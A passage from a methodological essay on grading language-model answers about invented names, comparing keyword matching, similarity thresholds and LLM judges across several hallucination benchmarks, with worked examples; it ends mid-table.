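Jung and Gonen recognize that an answer can fit more than one of the six categories, but they have their grading model pick the one that describes it best. F could go under uncertainty because of its first sentence or under direct answer because of its second, and only uncertainty counts as an abstention.

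### Guesses from the parts of a name

Suppose a user asks what "entermolecule chemistry" means, and a model replies that the term is unfamiliar but, judging by its parts, might refer to the chemistry of large molecules in the gut. This looks like an acceptable guess under all three criteria, because the reply expresses doubt about the term and presents the interpretation as tentative. If the model instead replies that entermolecule chemistry *is* the study of large molecules in the gut, it has made up a field of science, even though the content is almost the same.

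Real answers often fall somewhere between these two. Bang and colleagues give their grader labeled examples, including two similar answers with opposite labels. Asked about an invented animal, "Psychomyiella retortus", a model answers that it "appears to be" a species of caddisfly, then describes caddisflies. The label is that the model believes the species exists. Asked about "Dalevo-M Granules", a model answers that this "seems to be a specific medication", but adds that the name isn't widely recognized and that it might be a regional brand. The label is that the model doesn't believe the medication exists.

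Both answers begin with a hedge. The labels presumably differ because only the answer about the granules then casts doubt on the name. That is a reasonable criterion, but the answer still leaves open the possibility that the granules are sold somewhere, so a patient might well start looking for them.

### Cautious wording around invented details

Claude 3's answer about the invented plant "Koponeniella brandegeei" is a harder test of how graders treat hedges. It ends with the cautious-sounding remark that this is about all the model can "confidently provide", and a grader looking for signs of uncertainty might pass it for that reason.

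However, the answer expresses confidence in the details it does give, so they are confident errors in the sense of Yona and colleagues. It also presents the plant as real and makes false claims about where it grows and what kind of plant it is. The answer therefore fails all three criteria.

Bang and colleagues observe that Claude models often express more uncertainty than other models, even when they accept an invented thing as real. Under the belief criterion, these answers still count as false acceptances. Claude 3 Sonnet has a false acceptance rate of 75.62% on invented plants and 93.62% on invented bacteria. Those rates don't show how many of the answers included any warning to the user. If some included a serious warning, they were probably less harmful than answers with none.

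Another problem with giving credit for warnings is that a model could add one to every answer. Yona and colleagues point out that a model that hedges uniformly provides no signal. If it is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence in every answer, its confidence matches its accuracy, but the user can't tell which answers to doubt. A tester therefore has to ask about real festivals as well as invented ones, to see whether the model hedges less about things it knows.

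### Refusals for another reason

A model can also decline to answer for reasons unrelated to whether the entity exists. When Bang and colleagues asked about invented medicines, the two Gemma 2 models refused to answer, as they do for any medicine. After checking some of the answers, Bang and colleagues gave both models a false acceptance rate of 0% on medicines.

Gemma 2 27B accepted an average of about 81% of the invented animals, plants and bacteria, so it is not especially good at detecting invented names. It accepted none of the invented medicines, which lowers its average over all four groups to 60.97%.

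This refusal does little harm to a patient who asks about a fake drug, but a tester can't learn from it whether the model can recognize the limits of its knowledge. It also may not clearly pass the belief criterion. "I can't give advice about Trixide-H Tablet, so please ask your pharmacist" suggests that the tablet exists, much like the answer about it that Bang and colleagues label as belief.

Definitions of abstention differ on whether the reason for not answering matters. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark that asks models for short overviews of named entities, counts an answer as an abstention if it refuses, deflects, avoids giving the requested information or contains only generic disclaimers. Bang and colleagues use a stricter definition for their short questions drawn from Wikipedia, counting an answer as a refusal only if the model lacks knowledge, lacks access to information or is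 uncertain.

In that Wikipedia task, trying to correct the question does not count as abstaining, because all the questions are valid. But when a question asks about an invented name, correcting it is one of the best things a model can do. Testers who borrow a definition of abstention from a test about real things could penalize good answers.

Graders can check for blanket refusals by asking the same kinds of questions about well-known real things. Jung and Gonen found that the models that abstained most on invented names, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, also tended to abstain more on common real ones. Some of these models' apparent success may come from a general reluctance to answer.

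### A plain "no"

The best short answer to "Does the Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival exist?" seems to be "No". This answer easily passes the belief and claim criteria, but it isn't strictly an abstention, because the model has answered directly and without expressing doubt.

None of Jung and Gonen's six categories fits this answer well. The Uncertainty category covers models that don't know or can't confirm that the thing exists, and a direct answer has to treat the thing as real. Their questions about existence also vary in wording, so "No" admits a lack of knowledge in reply to "Have you heard of X?" but denies that X is real in reply to "Is X a real event?"

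A sensible grader would pass both abstentions and correct denials, but one who took "abstain" literally would count the denials as hallucinations. Across the six main models Jung and Gonen tested, the average hallucination rate was 16.2% on questions about existence and 33.4% on questions about meaning, so the grader probably passed most denials. Llama 3.1 8B was an exception. On a subset of invented terms, its rate was 14.34% on questions about existence and 0.94% on questions about dates. The published rates are compatible with two explanations: the model may answer "yes" more readily than it gives a date, or the grader may have failed some of its denials.

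There is some reason to prefer "I have no record of a festival by that name" to "No such festival exists", because the search for the festival could have missed something. If the festival turns out to be real, the second answer is false, but the first can still be true. A pass/fail label does not record this difference.

### Invention that the user asked for

"It was founded in 1998 by two film students" is a fabrication if a user asks when a nonexistent entity was founded, but it is fine in a short story the user requested. Bang and colleagues note that it can be good for a model to invent things when writing fiction, and Yona and colleagues also exclude creative work from their proposal. Bang and colleagues relied on this ability to name invented historical events for their test, telling models that they were writing fiction about a country and needed a creative name for an event that didn't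 already exist.

The grader therefore needs to see the user's request as well as the answer. In Liu and colleagues' framework, the story could serve as the reference world, and the model would be hallucinating only if its answer contradicted the story.

Some requests leave the user's intention unclear. Someone who asks for a promotional paragraph for the Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival may be planning a new festival, or may think it already exists and expect real facts. A model could write the paragraph and warn that it made up the details. A strict grader applying the belief criterion might fail this answer for writing as if the festival existed, but the answer seems helpful. Bang and colleagues avoid the problem by wording their questions so that the user clearly wants information.

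### False statements inside abstentions

A model can correctly decline to answer and still include a false claim in its response. Of the 64 abstentions that Jung and Gonen read, 23 (35.9%) contained specific factual claims about related things. Eleven of those 23, or 17.2% of all 64, contained hallucinated information.

The sample of 64 answers is small. If it were random, the true share of abstentions that contain hallucinated information could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 28%. The share would also vary by model, because a model that only says "I don't know" makes no claims that could be false.

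One example concerns the invented "Delta Air train crash". Mistral 7B replies that this isn't a widely known incident, then describes a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles International Airport on November 1, 2017. Users may trust the second part of the reply more because the first part sounds cautious.

The people who write the grading instructions can miss similar mistakes. In one of Bang and colleagues' labeled examples, a model's response is that it found nothing on the invented species "Pseudopagurodes crinita", but it describes the real genus *Pseudopagurodes* as hermit crabs in the family Diogenidae. The example is correctly labeled as not treating the species as real. But zoologists place the genus in the family Paguridae, so the response contains a factual error.

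Answers like these can pass both the belief criterion and the abstention criterion because their false statements are about something other than the invented name. The claim criterion can catch them, but only if the grader checks facts about real trains and crabs. Much of the appeal of invented names was that they made such checks unnecessary.

A binary label also doesn't show how many false claims an answer contains. B counts as one hallucination, and so would a five-paragraph history of the festival with invented founders, sponsors and prizewinners. The formal definition from Liu and colleagues has the same limitation, because one false claim is enough to meet it. HaluEval 2.0, a set of 8,770 questions that Bang and colleagues review, addresses this by measuring both the proportion of false statements in each answer and the proportion of answers with at least one.

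Another option is to grade on a scale. In *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues gave 57 models the names of 200 invented bacteria and asked them to rate their own knowledge of each. A model earned three points for refusing or reporting no information, two for claiming limited knowledge, one for intermediate and none for extensive, and its score was the average over all the names. The scale separates a model that claims limited knowledge of an invented name from one that claims extensive knowledge. With a binary label, the tester has to decide whether "limited" counts as a hallucination, and counting it raises the worst model's hallucination rate from about 65% to about 92%.

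But these models only rated their knowledge of the bacteria, so the scores can't show how much the models would have made up if asked to describe them. One of the three versions of the question also had no option for reporting no information, so a model that followed the instructions had to claim at least limited knowledge of a bacterium that doesn't exist.

For ordinary written answers, a grader could instead record separately whether the answer treats the festival as real, whether it gives details about it, and whether it says anything false about other things. That would distinguish E from B, and both from the answer about the Delta shuttle. The first two labels require only careful reading, so a tester who can't check facts about real things could still use them.

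## Grading by keywords and phrases

To grade thousands of answers cheaply, a tester can have a program search each one for phrases that people use when they don't know something. The basic algorithm has three steps:

1. Normalize the text, for example by putting it all in lower case and replacing curly apostrophes with straight ones.
2. Search it for each phrase on a list, such as "I don't know", "I'm not certain" and "no information".
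3. Label the answer an abstention if it contains any of the phrases, and a fabrication if it contains none.

Normalization matters because the program compares characters, not meanings. If the list has "don't" with a straight apostrophe and the model writes it with a curly one, a search of the raw text won't find a match.

The program never looks for invented content. Fabrication is just the default label, and even a blank answer gets it.

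The next table applies this short list to the six answers about the Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival. The last column uses the belief criterion, which fails any answer that treats the festival as real.

| Answer | Phrase found | Label | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "I have no record of a festival by that name." | None | Fabrication | No, a false alarm |
| B: "It was founded in 1998 by two film students." | None | Fabrication | Yes |
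| C: "I'm not certain, but it was founded in 1998." | "I'm not certain" | Abstention | No, a miss |
| D: "You may mean the Melbourne International Film Festival." | None | Fabrication | No, a false alarm |
| E: "No founding date is recorded for this festival." | None | Fabrication | Yes |
| F: "I don't know of it. It began in 1998 as a student event." | "I don't know" | Abstention | No, a miss |

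The program grades two of the six answers correctly. These answers are deliberately awkward, so that result doesn't estimate its accuracy on ordinary ones, but the same kinds of error can occur there too. Answer A means much the same as "I have no information about it", but its wording isn't on the list. Answers C and F contain listed phrases, and the program ignores the date that follows.

The program labels D and E "fabrication" only because no phrase matched. For E, this happens to agree with the belief criterion, but the program doesn't detect that E presupposes a festival. It would label E the same way if the festival were real and the answer true.

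### Lengthening the list

Adding "no record" and "you may mean" to the list lets the program label A and D correctly, so it gets four of the six right. But fabrications can contain these phrases too. The program labeled "It was founded in 1998, though no record of the first program survives" a fabrication under the short list, but now labels it an abstention.

Adding a phrase can only move answers from "fabrication" to "abstention". This can reduce false alarms, but it can also increase misses. It can never raise the reported hallucination rate, so a tester who keeps adding phrases will tend to make every model look better.

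Removing a phrase has the opposite effect. Without "I'm not certain", the program would catch C, but it would also fail a model that said "I'm not certain that this festival exists". No list that includes "I don't know" can catch F.

Short, common words are the riskiest to add to the keyword list. "Unknown" appears in many real abstentions, but also in fabricated answers such as "founded in 1998 by two unknown film students". If the program ignores word boundaries, it will also find "no information" inside "piano information".

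The name itself can also cause a match. If a test asks about an invented film called *The Unknown Harbor*, every answer that repeats the title contains "unknown". The tester can avoid this by deleting the name from each answer before the search.

### Patterns, openings and dates

Instead of fixed phrases, a program can search for patterns that each cover several wordings. Lu and colleagues wrote a small set of these patterns for their test of made-up subjects and also used an LLM judge. The patterns cover wordings such as "I do not have information", "could not find", "not specified", "fictional" and "cannot answer".

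In one example, Gemma 7B replied that it did "not have any information" when asked about the father of a made-up Emily Brown. A search for the fixed phrase "I do not have information" would miss this reply because of the word "any", but a pattern that makes the word optional could match it.

A broader pattern, like a longer list, can mistake a hallucination for a refusal. Some questions in this test ask for the secret identity of a made-up superhero. If a model replied that Captain Dorro is a fictional hero whose real name is John Dorro, a search for "fictional" would label the reply a refusal, even though the model made up the name.

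Another variant searches only the opening of the answer, perhaps the first sentence, on the assumption that a model that declines usually does so at once, while a later "I don't know" often concerns a detail. This variant correctly fails the answer "It was founded in 1998. I don't know who ran it." It doesn't help with C or F, which both open with the listed phrase.

It also creates false alarms, because some models begin with a pleasantry. Gemma's reply about Emily Brown starts with "Sure, here is the answer:" before it declines. The answer about the invented Dalevo-M Granules would have a similar problem, since its doubts come later.

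For some questions, a program can search for the fabricated detail instead. If the question asks when the festival was founded, the program could label any answer with a four-digit year a fabrication and any other answer an abstention. It would grade five of the six answers correctly under the belief criterion, including C and F, and misgrade only E.

That is a big improvement, but it relies on years being easy to recognize. A program can't search as easily for an invented founder or a false description of a plant. The rule also penalizes models for giving correct dates for real things. "You may mean the Melbourne International Film Festival, which began in 1952" would fail, although it is a better answer than D.

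### Similarity to stock sentences

Matching phrases or patterns depends on exact wording. Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tried to avoid this by comparing the meaning of an answer with stock sentences that express uncertainty. Their test has 1,032 questions with no definite answer, such as whether humans will ever discover alien life, and 2,337 questions that have one.

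To get the stock sentences, they put 100 of the questions to OpenAI's GPT-3 and InstructGPT models and picked 16 sentences expressing uncertainty from the answers. These include "The answer is unknown", "There is much debate", "It is impossible to know" and "I'm not sure".

They then used SimCSE, a model that represents sentences as lists of numbers so that a program can measure how similar they are. Let t be the answer, u₁ to u₁₆ the stock sentences, f the similarity function and T a threshold. The rule is:

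t expresses uncertainty if f(t, uᵢ) > T for at least one i

A long answer can score low against a short stock sentence just because it is long, so they compared the stock sentence with overlapping chunks of the answer, each five units (presumably words) long.

To choose the threshold, Yin and colleagues generated 100 new answers and marked by hand which ones expressed uncertainty. In the table below, precision is the share of answers flagged by the program that were also marked by hand, and recall is the share of hand-marked answers that the program flagged.

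| Threshold | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100% | 70% |
| 0.85 | 100% | 75% |
| 0.75 | 100% | 85% |
| 0.70 | 89.47% | 90% |
| 0.65 | 86.95% | 90% |

Lowering the threshold has a similar effect to lengthening a phrase list. At 0.95, the program overlooks 30% of the uncertain answers, which would be false alarms in a test for fabrication. At 0.70, it overlooks only 10%, but it also starts to label some answers as uncertain when they express no uncertainty, and these would be misses.

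They chose 0.75, which gave the highest F1 score, 91.89%. F1 combines precision and recall into one number and is high only if both are.

That score would probably be lower on other models, because the threshold was chosen on the same 100 answers used to measure accuracy. Recall also moves in steps of five points, which suggests that only about 20 of the answers expressed uncertainty and that one answer could shift recall by about five points. However, the precision figures at the two lowest thresholds don't quite fit a count of 20.

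The 100 answers came from text-davinci-002, which is closely related to the models that supplied the stock sentences. Yin and colleagues then applied the method to 20 models, including Meta's LLaMA and models derived from it. They acknowledge that the method may miss the ways other models express uncertainty.

These errors may account for some of the gap between GPT-4 and humans in the paper's main result. The paper also uses F1 to measure how well a model recognizes unanswerable questions, and GPT-4 scored 75.47%, while two human volunteers averaged 84.93%. But the program had to detect GPT-4's uncertainty from its wording, while the volunteers apparently just judged the questions. If the program finds 85% of uncertain answers and makes no other errors, a model that is uncertain about exactly the right questions will score only about 92%.

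The wording of the prompt may have mattered too. In one version, Yin and colleagues told models that "The answer is unknown" was an appropriate reply to an unanswerable question, and in another, they showed sample answers that ended with almost the same words. "The answer is unknown" is also the first sentence on their stock list.

They report that the samples raised the score of davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, by 27.96% over the plain question. The samples may have made the model better at recognizing unanswerable questions, but they also taught it to express uncertainty in words the program could easily detect.

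This method would need new stock sentences for invented names. "It is difficult to predict" makes sense as an answer to a question about the future, but not to one about when a festival was founded. None of the 16 sentences says that something doesn't exist. The rule also ignores the rest of an answer once one chunk matches, so F could still pass.

### UnknownBench

*Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces UnknownBench, the closest test to the festival example. (This is a different group from the Liu and colleagues who define hallucination in terms of false claims.) UnknownBench includes 2,078 questions about invented animals, foods, medicines, sports, countries and other concepts, such as "What is the capital city of Eprurg?" It also has questions with false premises, and real questions in which an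 invented word replaces one of the nouns.

The paper detects refusals by searching for keywords that indicate abstention, apology or denial. It reports that its human evaluation showed a close match with human judgment, but gives neither the keyword list nor a figure for the agreement. A reader therefore can't tell how the search would have treated answers like C and F.

Adding denials to the keyword list should help with replies like "There is no such festival", which a list built only around "I don't know" would mark as hallucinations. But a model can deny one detail and invent another. An apology is even weaker evidence that the model didn't hallucinate, since it can write "Sorry for the confusion, the festival began in 1998".

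Liu, Wang and colleagues also asked about real things, which gives some idea of how often the keywords appear in answers that needn't be refusals. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 refused 65.1% of the unanswerable questions and 12.1% of the answerable ones. The rates were 7.4% and 7.1% for the smallest Llama 2 model before any training as a chat assistant.

The Llama model is unlikely to have been declining to answer in all those cases, because it was not trained to decline. Some of the 7% may be accidental matches, such as a denial in an ordinary answer. The paper also reports the difference between the two rates, which is 53.0 points for GPT-4 and 0.3 for Llama. Subtracting one rate from the other removes the effect of accidental matches if they are equally common in both sets of questions.

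Keywords might have worked well in this test because models were asked for no more than one sentence and, as Liu, Wang and colleagues found when they read the answers, rarely hedged unless they refused outright. In a typical fabrication, Claude 2 said that the invented food "Iron Soy Jelly" usually contains water, sugar, iron powder and soybean powder. If most answers are either plain refusals or confident inventions like this one, answers like C and F will be rare.

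That may be less true of other models. For example, a keyword search could wrongly credit the Claude models in *HalluLens* with abstaining, because they often hedged while accepting an invented thing as real.

### Refusals in a study of model internals

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found signals inside small language models that tend to be active when the model reads a name it doesn't recognize. They then strengthened these signals and used phrase matching to test whether the model refused more often.

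Most of the names in the paper belong to real basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata. A name counted as unknown if the model answered every question about it incorrectly. To count refusals, the researchers searched the answers for common refusal phrases, such as "Unfortunately, I don't have access to real-time information". The paper gives only that one example and reports no check of the search's accuracy, though the researchers have released their code.

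They also show how Gemma 2 2B answered a question about the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, a basketball player it didn't know, as they strengthened the signal by different amounts. Without any change, it said that he was born in Berlin. With the signal strengthened, its replies included:

- "I do not have access to real-time information"
- "I couldn't find any information about a player named Leo Barnhorst"
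- a request for the correct spelling of the player's name
- a suggestion that the user meant Leo Barnhart, "a professional soccer player"

The first reply has "do not" where the published example has "don't", so a search for that exact example would fail unless the program also expanded contractions. The request for a spelling contains no admission of ignorance. The last reply is hard even for a person to grade, because it proposes another name, as D does, but also makes a claim about him.

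Grading errors matter more when the measured effect is small. Ferrando and colleagues found that strengthening the "unknown" signal made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every question about unknown names, far more than it did normally. A few wrong labels couldn't produce a change that large. But strengthening the opposite signal, for names the model recognizes, reduced refusals only slightly. Changing a model's internals can change how it words its refusals, so the phrase list might account for some of a difference that small.

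### Measured accuracy on invented names

Lu and colleagues report much better numbers for invented names. They ran their patterns on 24,000 answers from an earlier stage of their experiment, and the resulting labels matched those from their LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 96.4% of the answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.928.

If we treat Gemini's labels as correct, the patterns had a false alarm rate of 5.7% and a miss rate of 1.7%. Together with the overall agreement, these rates imply that a little under half of the answers were refusals, with roughly 650 false alarms and 200 misses. The hallucination rate from the patterns was therefore about two percentage points higher than the rate from Gemini's labels.

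This compares the patterns with Gemini, another automatic grader, not with people. But Gemini's labels matched human labels on all 200 answers that people checked, so the two plausibly differ on no more than 1.5% of answers. The patterns therefore probably agreed with human judgment on 95% to 98% of the answers.

The result may not hold for tests with longer answers, since these models had to reply with a single short phrase. Lu and colleagues also count any specific guess as a hallucination, even a hedged one, so an answer like C would be a missed hallucination whenever a pattern matched its hedge. The low miss rate suggests that such answers were rare in their test, so it doesn't show that patterns can handle them.

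Yin and colleagues measured the 85% recall directly against human labels, but they used a small sample of answers from an old model, and their questions weren't about invented names. Neither study shows how well phrase matching works on a multi-paragraph answer from a current chatbot.

### Model, language and length

Grading with a phrase list is less accurate for some models than others, because developers train them to decline in different ways. Suppose one model usually says "I don't know" and another says "There doesn't seem to be a festival by that name". With the short list above, the second model is wrongly marked as hallucinating nearly every time it answers properly. This error can be large enough to reverse the ranking of two models.

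If a tester builds the list from a few models' answers, the grading will tend to favor those models and others with similar training. The list can also become less accurate when a developer releases a new version of a model with a different style. Before comparing models, a tester should at least read a sample of each one's unmatched answers to look for phrases missing from the list.

A grader that searches only for English phrases will label every refusal in Portuguese a fabrication, unless the refusal includes one of those phrases. Translating the list helps, but some languages allow more variations of the same phrase than English does. For example, a German list might include "ich weiß nicht" ("I don't know"). A model could write "Ich weiß es nicht" or "Das weiß ich nicht", which mean almost the same thing, and the search would find neither. If the German list is less complete than the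 English one, a model will seem to hallucinate more in German even if it refuses just as often in both languages.

False alarms should be rarer when answers are longer, because a longer refusal is more likely to include at least one listed phrase. But missed fabrications should be more common, since a longer fabrication is also more likely to include one by accident. For example, an invented history of the festival might mention that there is "no information" about its first winners.

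Suppose 1% of the sentences in fabricated answers contain a phrase that the grader counts as an abstention. A one-sentence fabrication then has a 1% chance of being graded as an abstention, and a 20-sentence fabrication has a chance of 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, if the sentences are independent. A model that writes longer fabrications could therefore get a lower measured hallucination rate just because of their length.

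### When phrase matching is good enough

Despite these problems, phrase matching costs almost nothing, and an ordinary computer can search 24,000 short answers in seconds. It also gives the same labels every time. Lu and colleagues describe their patterns as an aid to reproducing their work offline, since rerunning their LLM judge requires access to Google's service, and a company can change or withdraw a model.

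The method is also easy to inspect. If it counts F as an abstention, anyone with the list can see that the phrase "I don't know" was the reason. A critic can also change the list and grade the saved answers again. Both checks require the tester to publish the list with the results.

Phrase matching works best on tests that restrict how models can answer. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024) uses "I don't know" as a fixed template for refusals in its dataset. If a model learns to decline only in those words, a list with one phrase is enough.

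Testers can also use the prompt to request a fixed phrase. In one version of their test, Lu and colleagues told models to answer only if they knew the answer, and otherwise to reply with exactly "I don't know". The program can then check whether the whole answer is that phrase, instead of searching for it inside a longer answer. This check would catch F, because it goes on to give a date. It would still wrongly flag a model that ignored the instruction and wrote "No such festival exists".

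But an instruction like this also changes what the test measures. Qwen2.5 7B had an average hallucination rate of 87.1% when asked for a short phrase, 27.2% with no special instruction, and zero when told to say "I don't know" if it didn't know. For Mistral 7B, the three rates were 48.0%, 26.7% and 3.9%. The fixed reply makes answers much easier to grade, but most people who ask a chatbot about a festival don't include such an instruction.

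## Grading by a language model

Most people who ask a chatbot about a festival let it answer in its own words, and a phrase list works poorly on such answers. A language model can assess the whole answer. It can classify "There doesn't seem to be a festival by that name" as an abstention even if nobody anticipated that wording. It can also detect that answer F, "I don't know of it. It began in 1998 as a student event", goes on to give a date.

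To use a language model as a judge, a tester writes one instruction template. A program fills in the template for each answer and sends it to the judge, which returns a label. An LLM judge can probably interpret answers better than a phrase list can, but its labels still depend on the rule in the instruction, and researchers have written quite different rules.

### What the judge receives and returns

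The table compares the judges in three studies of invented names.

| | Bang and colleagues | Jung and Gonen | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| What it receives | Name and answer | Name, question and answer | Question and answer |
| Does the instruction say the name is invented? | No | Yes | No |
| What it returns | Whether the answer shows belief | Whether the answer is an abstention | Refusal or hallucination, a confidence score and a reason |

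Bang and colleagues publish their grading instructions for species and medicines, but not for businesses, events and products. The published instructions omit the user's question, which does little harm because every question in their test asks for information about the name. In a test that also asks whether things exist, the judge would need the question to interpret a bare "No".

Their instructions to the judge also include several labeled examples. In one, a model describes the made-up species "Cheumatopsyche cingulatus" as an earthworm, and the label is that the model believes the species exists. *Cheumatopsyche* is a real genus of caddisflies, so the answer is wrong about the genus too, but the judge can grade it without that information because it only has to decide whether the answer treats the species as real.

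All three judges must reply in a fixed format, usually a short piece of text with named fields, so that a program can read the label. If Gemini returned no valid label, Lu and colleagues ran it again until it did. It is easy to make mistakes when specifying the format. For their short Wikipedia questions, Bang and colleagues tell the judge to choose between "correct", "incorrect" and "unverifiable", but end the same instruction by asking for a yes or no. The judge's high accuracy on that task suggests that this caused few errors, but a program that expects one of three words could easily mishandle a "Yes".

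The reason that Lu and colleagues request makes it easier to find out why a label is wrong, but it may not make the label more accurate. The judge writes the label first, so the written reason comes too late to affect it unless the judge has already reasoned before starting its reply. The confidence score could help a tester choose which answers to give to a person. However, the score is also just text that the judge writes, and it is 1.0, the maximum, in both of the paper's printed examples.

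Some answers never reach the judge because the model doesn't finish them. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and GPT-OSS 20B often ran out of space before finishing. At its medium reasoning setting, it finished only 24.53% of its answers to questions about places connected with 1,060 invented terms. Jung and Gonen calculated its hallucination rate of 43.85% from those finished answers alone, or about 114 hallucinations in 260 answers. Counting the unfinished answers as free of hallucinations would lower the rate to about 11%. Leaving them out seems right, because nobody knows what the model would have written, but the 43.85% then describes only about a quarter of the questions.

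### How the wording changes the label

Bang and colleagues ask their judge whether the AI "believes the species exists or not". Jung and Gonen tell their judge to return true if the model "appropriately abstains with sufficient uncertainty", and false if it gives information about the term as if it exists, without enough caveats or uncertainty. Lu and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination if it gives a specific value, such as a name or a city, for the thing the question asks about.

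These rules lead to different labels for the three hardest festival answers. Jung and Gonen appear in two rows because they wrote a separate instruction that sorts answers into six categories.

| Rule | C: "I'm not certain, but it was founded in 1998." | E: "No founding date is recorded for this festival." | F: "I don't know of it. It began in 1998 as a student event." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief (Bang and colleagues) | Hallucination | Hallucination | Hallucination |
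| Abstention, two labels (Jung and Gonen) | Could go either way | Could go either way | Probably hallucination |
| Abstention, six categories (Jung and Gonen) | Probably a direct answer, so a hallucination | Presumed existence, so an abstention | Direct answer or uncertainty |
| Specific value (Lu and colleagues) | Hallucination | Refusal | Hallucination |

These are the labels that the instructions seem to call for. A real judge might not follow them.

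C is easy to label under the rule from Lu and colleagues because their instruction gives an almost identical answer, "I am not sure, but his name might be John", as an example of a hallucination. Jung and Gonen give no such example in their two-label instruction, so the label depends on how much uncertainty the judge treats as "sufficient". That threshold might vary between answers and between models.

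Two of the studies use the same judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but their rules could lead it to label answer E differently without making a mistake. It should call E a refusal under the rule from Lu and colleagues, because E gives no date, but it could reasonably call E a hallucination under Jung and Gonen's two-label rule, because E describes the festival as if it exists.

The rule based on specific values seems to mislabel some fabrications as refusals. Lu and colleagues tell the judge to count an answer as a refusal if it is off topic or doesn't fit the definition of a hallucination. Suppose someone asks who the father of a made-up Emily Brown is, and the model replies that she was a Scottish painter who died in 1887. The reply is invented, but it doesn't name a father, so under this instruction the judge would seemingly have to label it a refusal. Phrase matching has the opposite default, since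 it labels any answer that the list doesn't cover a fabrication. The problem probably mattered little in their experiment because the models had to answer with a single short phrase, but the instruction would work poorly for grading whole paragraphs.

Jung and Gonen adapted their instructions from two broader tests. AbstentionBench covers many kinds of questions that a model can't or shouldn't answer, and CoCoNot covers requests that a model shouldn't simply go along with. This may explain why their definition of abstention is so wide. For example, answering a revised question counts as abstention. That can be a good response to a confused request, but the answer can contain a paragraph of facts about something else, which the judge isn't instructed to check.

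### Two labels or several

A judge with two labels has to draw only one distinction, and its labels convert directly into a rate. But very different answers can get the same label. For example, an answer that the model has never heard of the festival and a long account of a different festival can both count as abstaining.

The six-category instruction separates such answers, but more categories give the judge more ways to misclassify an answer. Some errors do little harm. An answer that expresses doubt about a name, suggests a similar one and asks for context counts as an abstention whichever of those three categories the judge chooses. Confusing presumed existence with a direct answer is more serious, since only a direct answer counts as a hallucination.

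Jung and Gonen also used the categories to compare invented names with real ones. Both judge instructions they list describe the user's question as being about a non-existing term. If they used the same wording for real names, the judge was told that real things don't exist before grading answers about them. This may not have changed many labels, because the judge mainly has to decide what kind of answer the model gave, but a neutral instruction would have been safer for that comparison.

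BullshitBench, which tests whether models push back on nonsensical questions, grades answers on a scale and averages three judges' scores. A scale suits answers such as C, which fall between a clear abstention and a confident invention. But judges have to apply the scale consistently, and readers have to know what each score means to interpret the average.

### One judge or a panel

Using several judges can reduce random mistakes. Suppose that three judges each mislabel 10% of answers and that their mistakes are independent. A majority vote is wrong only if at least two of them are wrong about the same answer, and the chance of that is

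3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%.

However, the judges' mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because language models learn from similar text and all three judges read the same instruction. If F's opening words mislead one judge, they may well mislead the others. A panel also can't fix an unclear rule. Three judges could agree that E is a refusal just because the instruction doesn't mention presuppositions.

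Averaging the judges' scores can also hide disagreement. On a scale from 0 (accepts the false premise) to 2 (clearly rejects it), scores of 0, 1 and 2 have the same average as three scores of 1. In the first case, the judges disagree about whether the answer accepts the premise, and a person should probably review the answer. Testers who use a panel should therefore publish each judge's score.

Bang and colleagues rotated models from three companies when inventing names but used only one model to judge the answers. They don't explain this choice, and the argument for using several companies' models seems to apply to judging too.

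Cost is one reason to use a single judge. Jung and Gonen asked six models four types of question about 62,411 names. If each model answered one question of each type for every name, there were about 1.5 million answers, and a panel of three judges would have had to produce about 4.5 million labels. They chose Gemini 2.5 Flash over other Gemini 2.5 models partly because it was faster and cheaper. A tester could use one judge for every answer and a panel for a random sample, which would at least show how often the judges disagree.

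Comparing judges can also help testers choose one. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, introduce BeQu, a test in which models list everything they know about a subject and a judge checks the statements. They tried seven judges and chose Gemma 4 26B, a fairly small open-weight model from Google, mostly because it agreed best with human labels. Its average kappa with the other six was 0.721, which is substantial agreement but still leaves many statements whose label depends on the choice of judge. These judges checked statements about real things against retrieved text. Nobody seems to have published a similar comparison for answers about invented names.

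### Whole answers or separate claims

Most judges give an answer about an invented name a single label. Bang and colleagues instead grade answers to long Wikipedia questions claim by claim. A judge first sets aside the answers in which the model declined. Llama-3.1-405B then splits the remaining answers into claims and checks each one against the five most relevant Wikipedia passages.

Each step can introduce errors. The example given for the splitting step is a sentence that describes the Japanese Empress's flag as square, with a white background and a chrysanthemum design like another flag's but smaller. The three resulting claims cover the chrysanthemum, the background and the shape, but not the design's smaller size, so the judge would miss an error in that detail. A splitter could also drop a hedge, turning "It may have been founded in 1998" into "It was founded in 1998".

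The search step can fail too. People who checked 500 claims found that it had missed relevant Wikipedia evidence 15.4% of the time. In 6.8% of cases the judge was right despite such a failure, as with the claim that human hair is made of keratin, which it may have recognized from its training. Training can make up for missing evidence in this way, but it could also lead a judge to accept an invented festival as real, a risk that hasn't been measured.

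Applying these steps to invented names creates another problem. Bang and colleagues count a claim as a hallucination if the passages neither support nor refute it. This rule correctly flags "The Melbourne Screams festival began in 1998", but it can also flag the true claim "There is no festival called Melbourne Screams", because Wikipedia has nothing to support either one. To avoid this error, the judge has to recognize the denial as a way of declining in the first step.

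Giordano and Razniewski counted claims about invented names without a judge. They made up 100 names, including the Valdora Strait and the National Archive of Future Events, and asked three models to list facts about each one as three-part statements (subject, relation and object). The models had to return an empty list if they didn't know the subject. Since there are no facts about these things, a program can simply count the statements.

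| Model | Names with at least one statement | Total statements | Statements per accepted name |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22 | 213 | About 10 |
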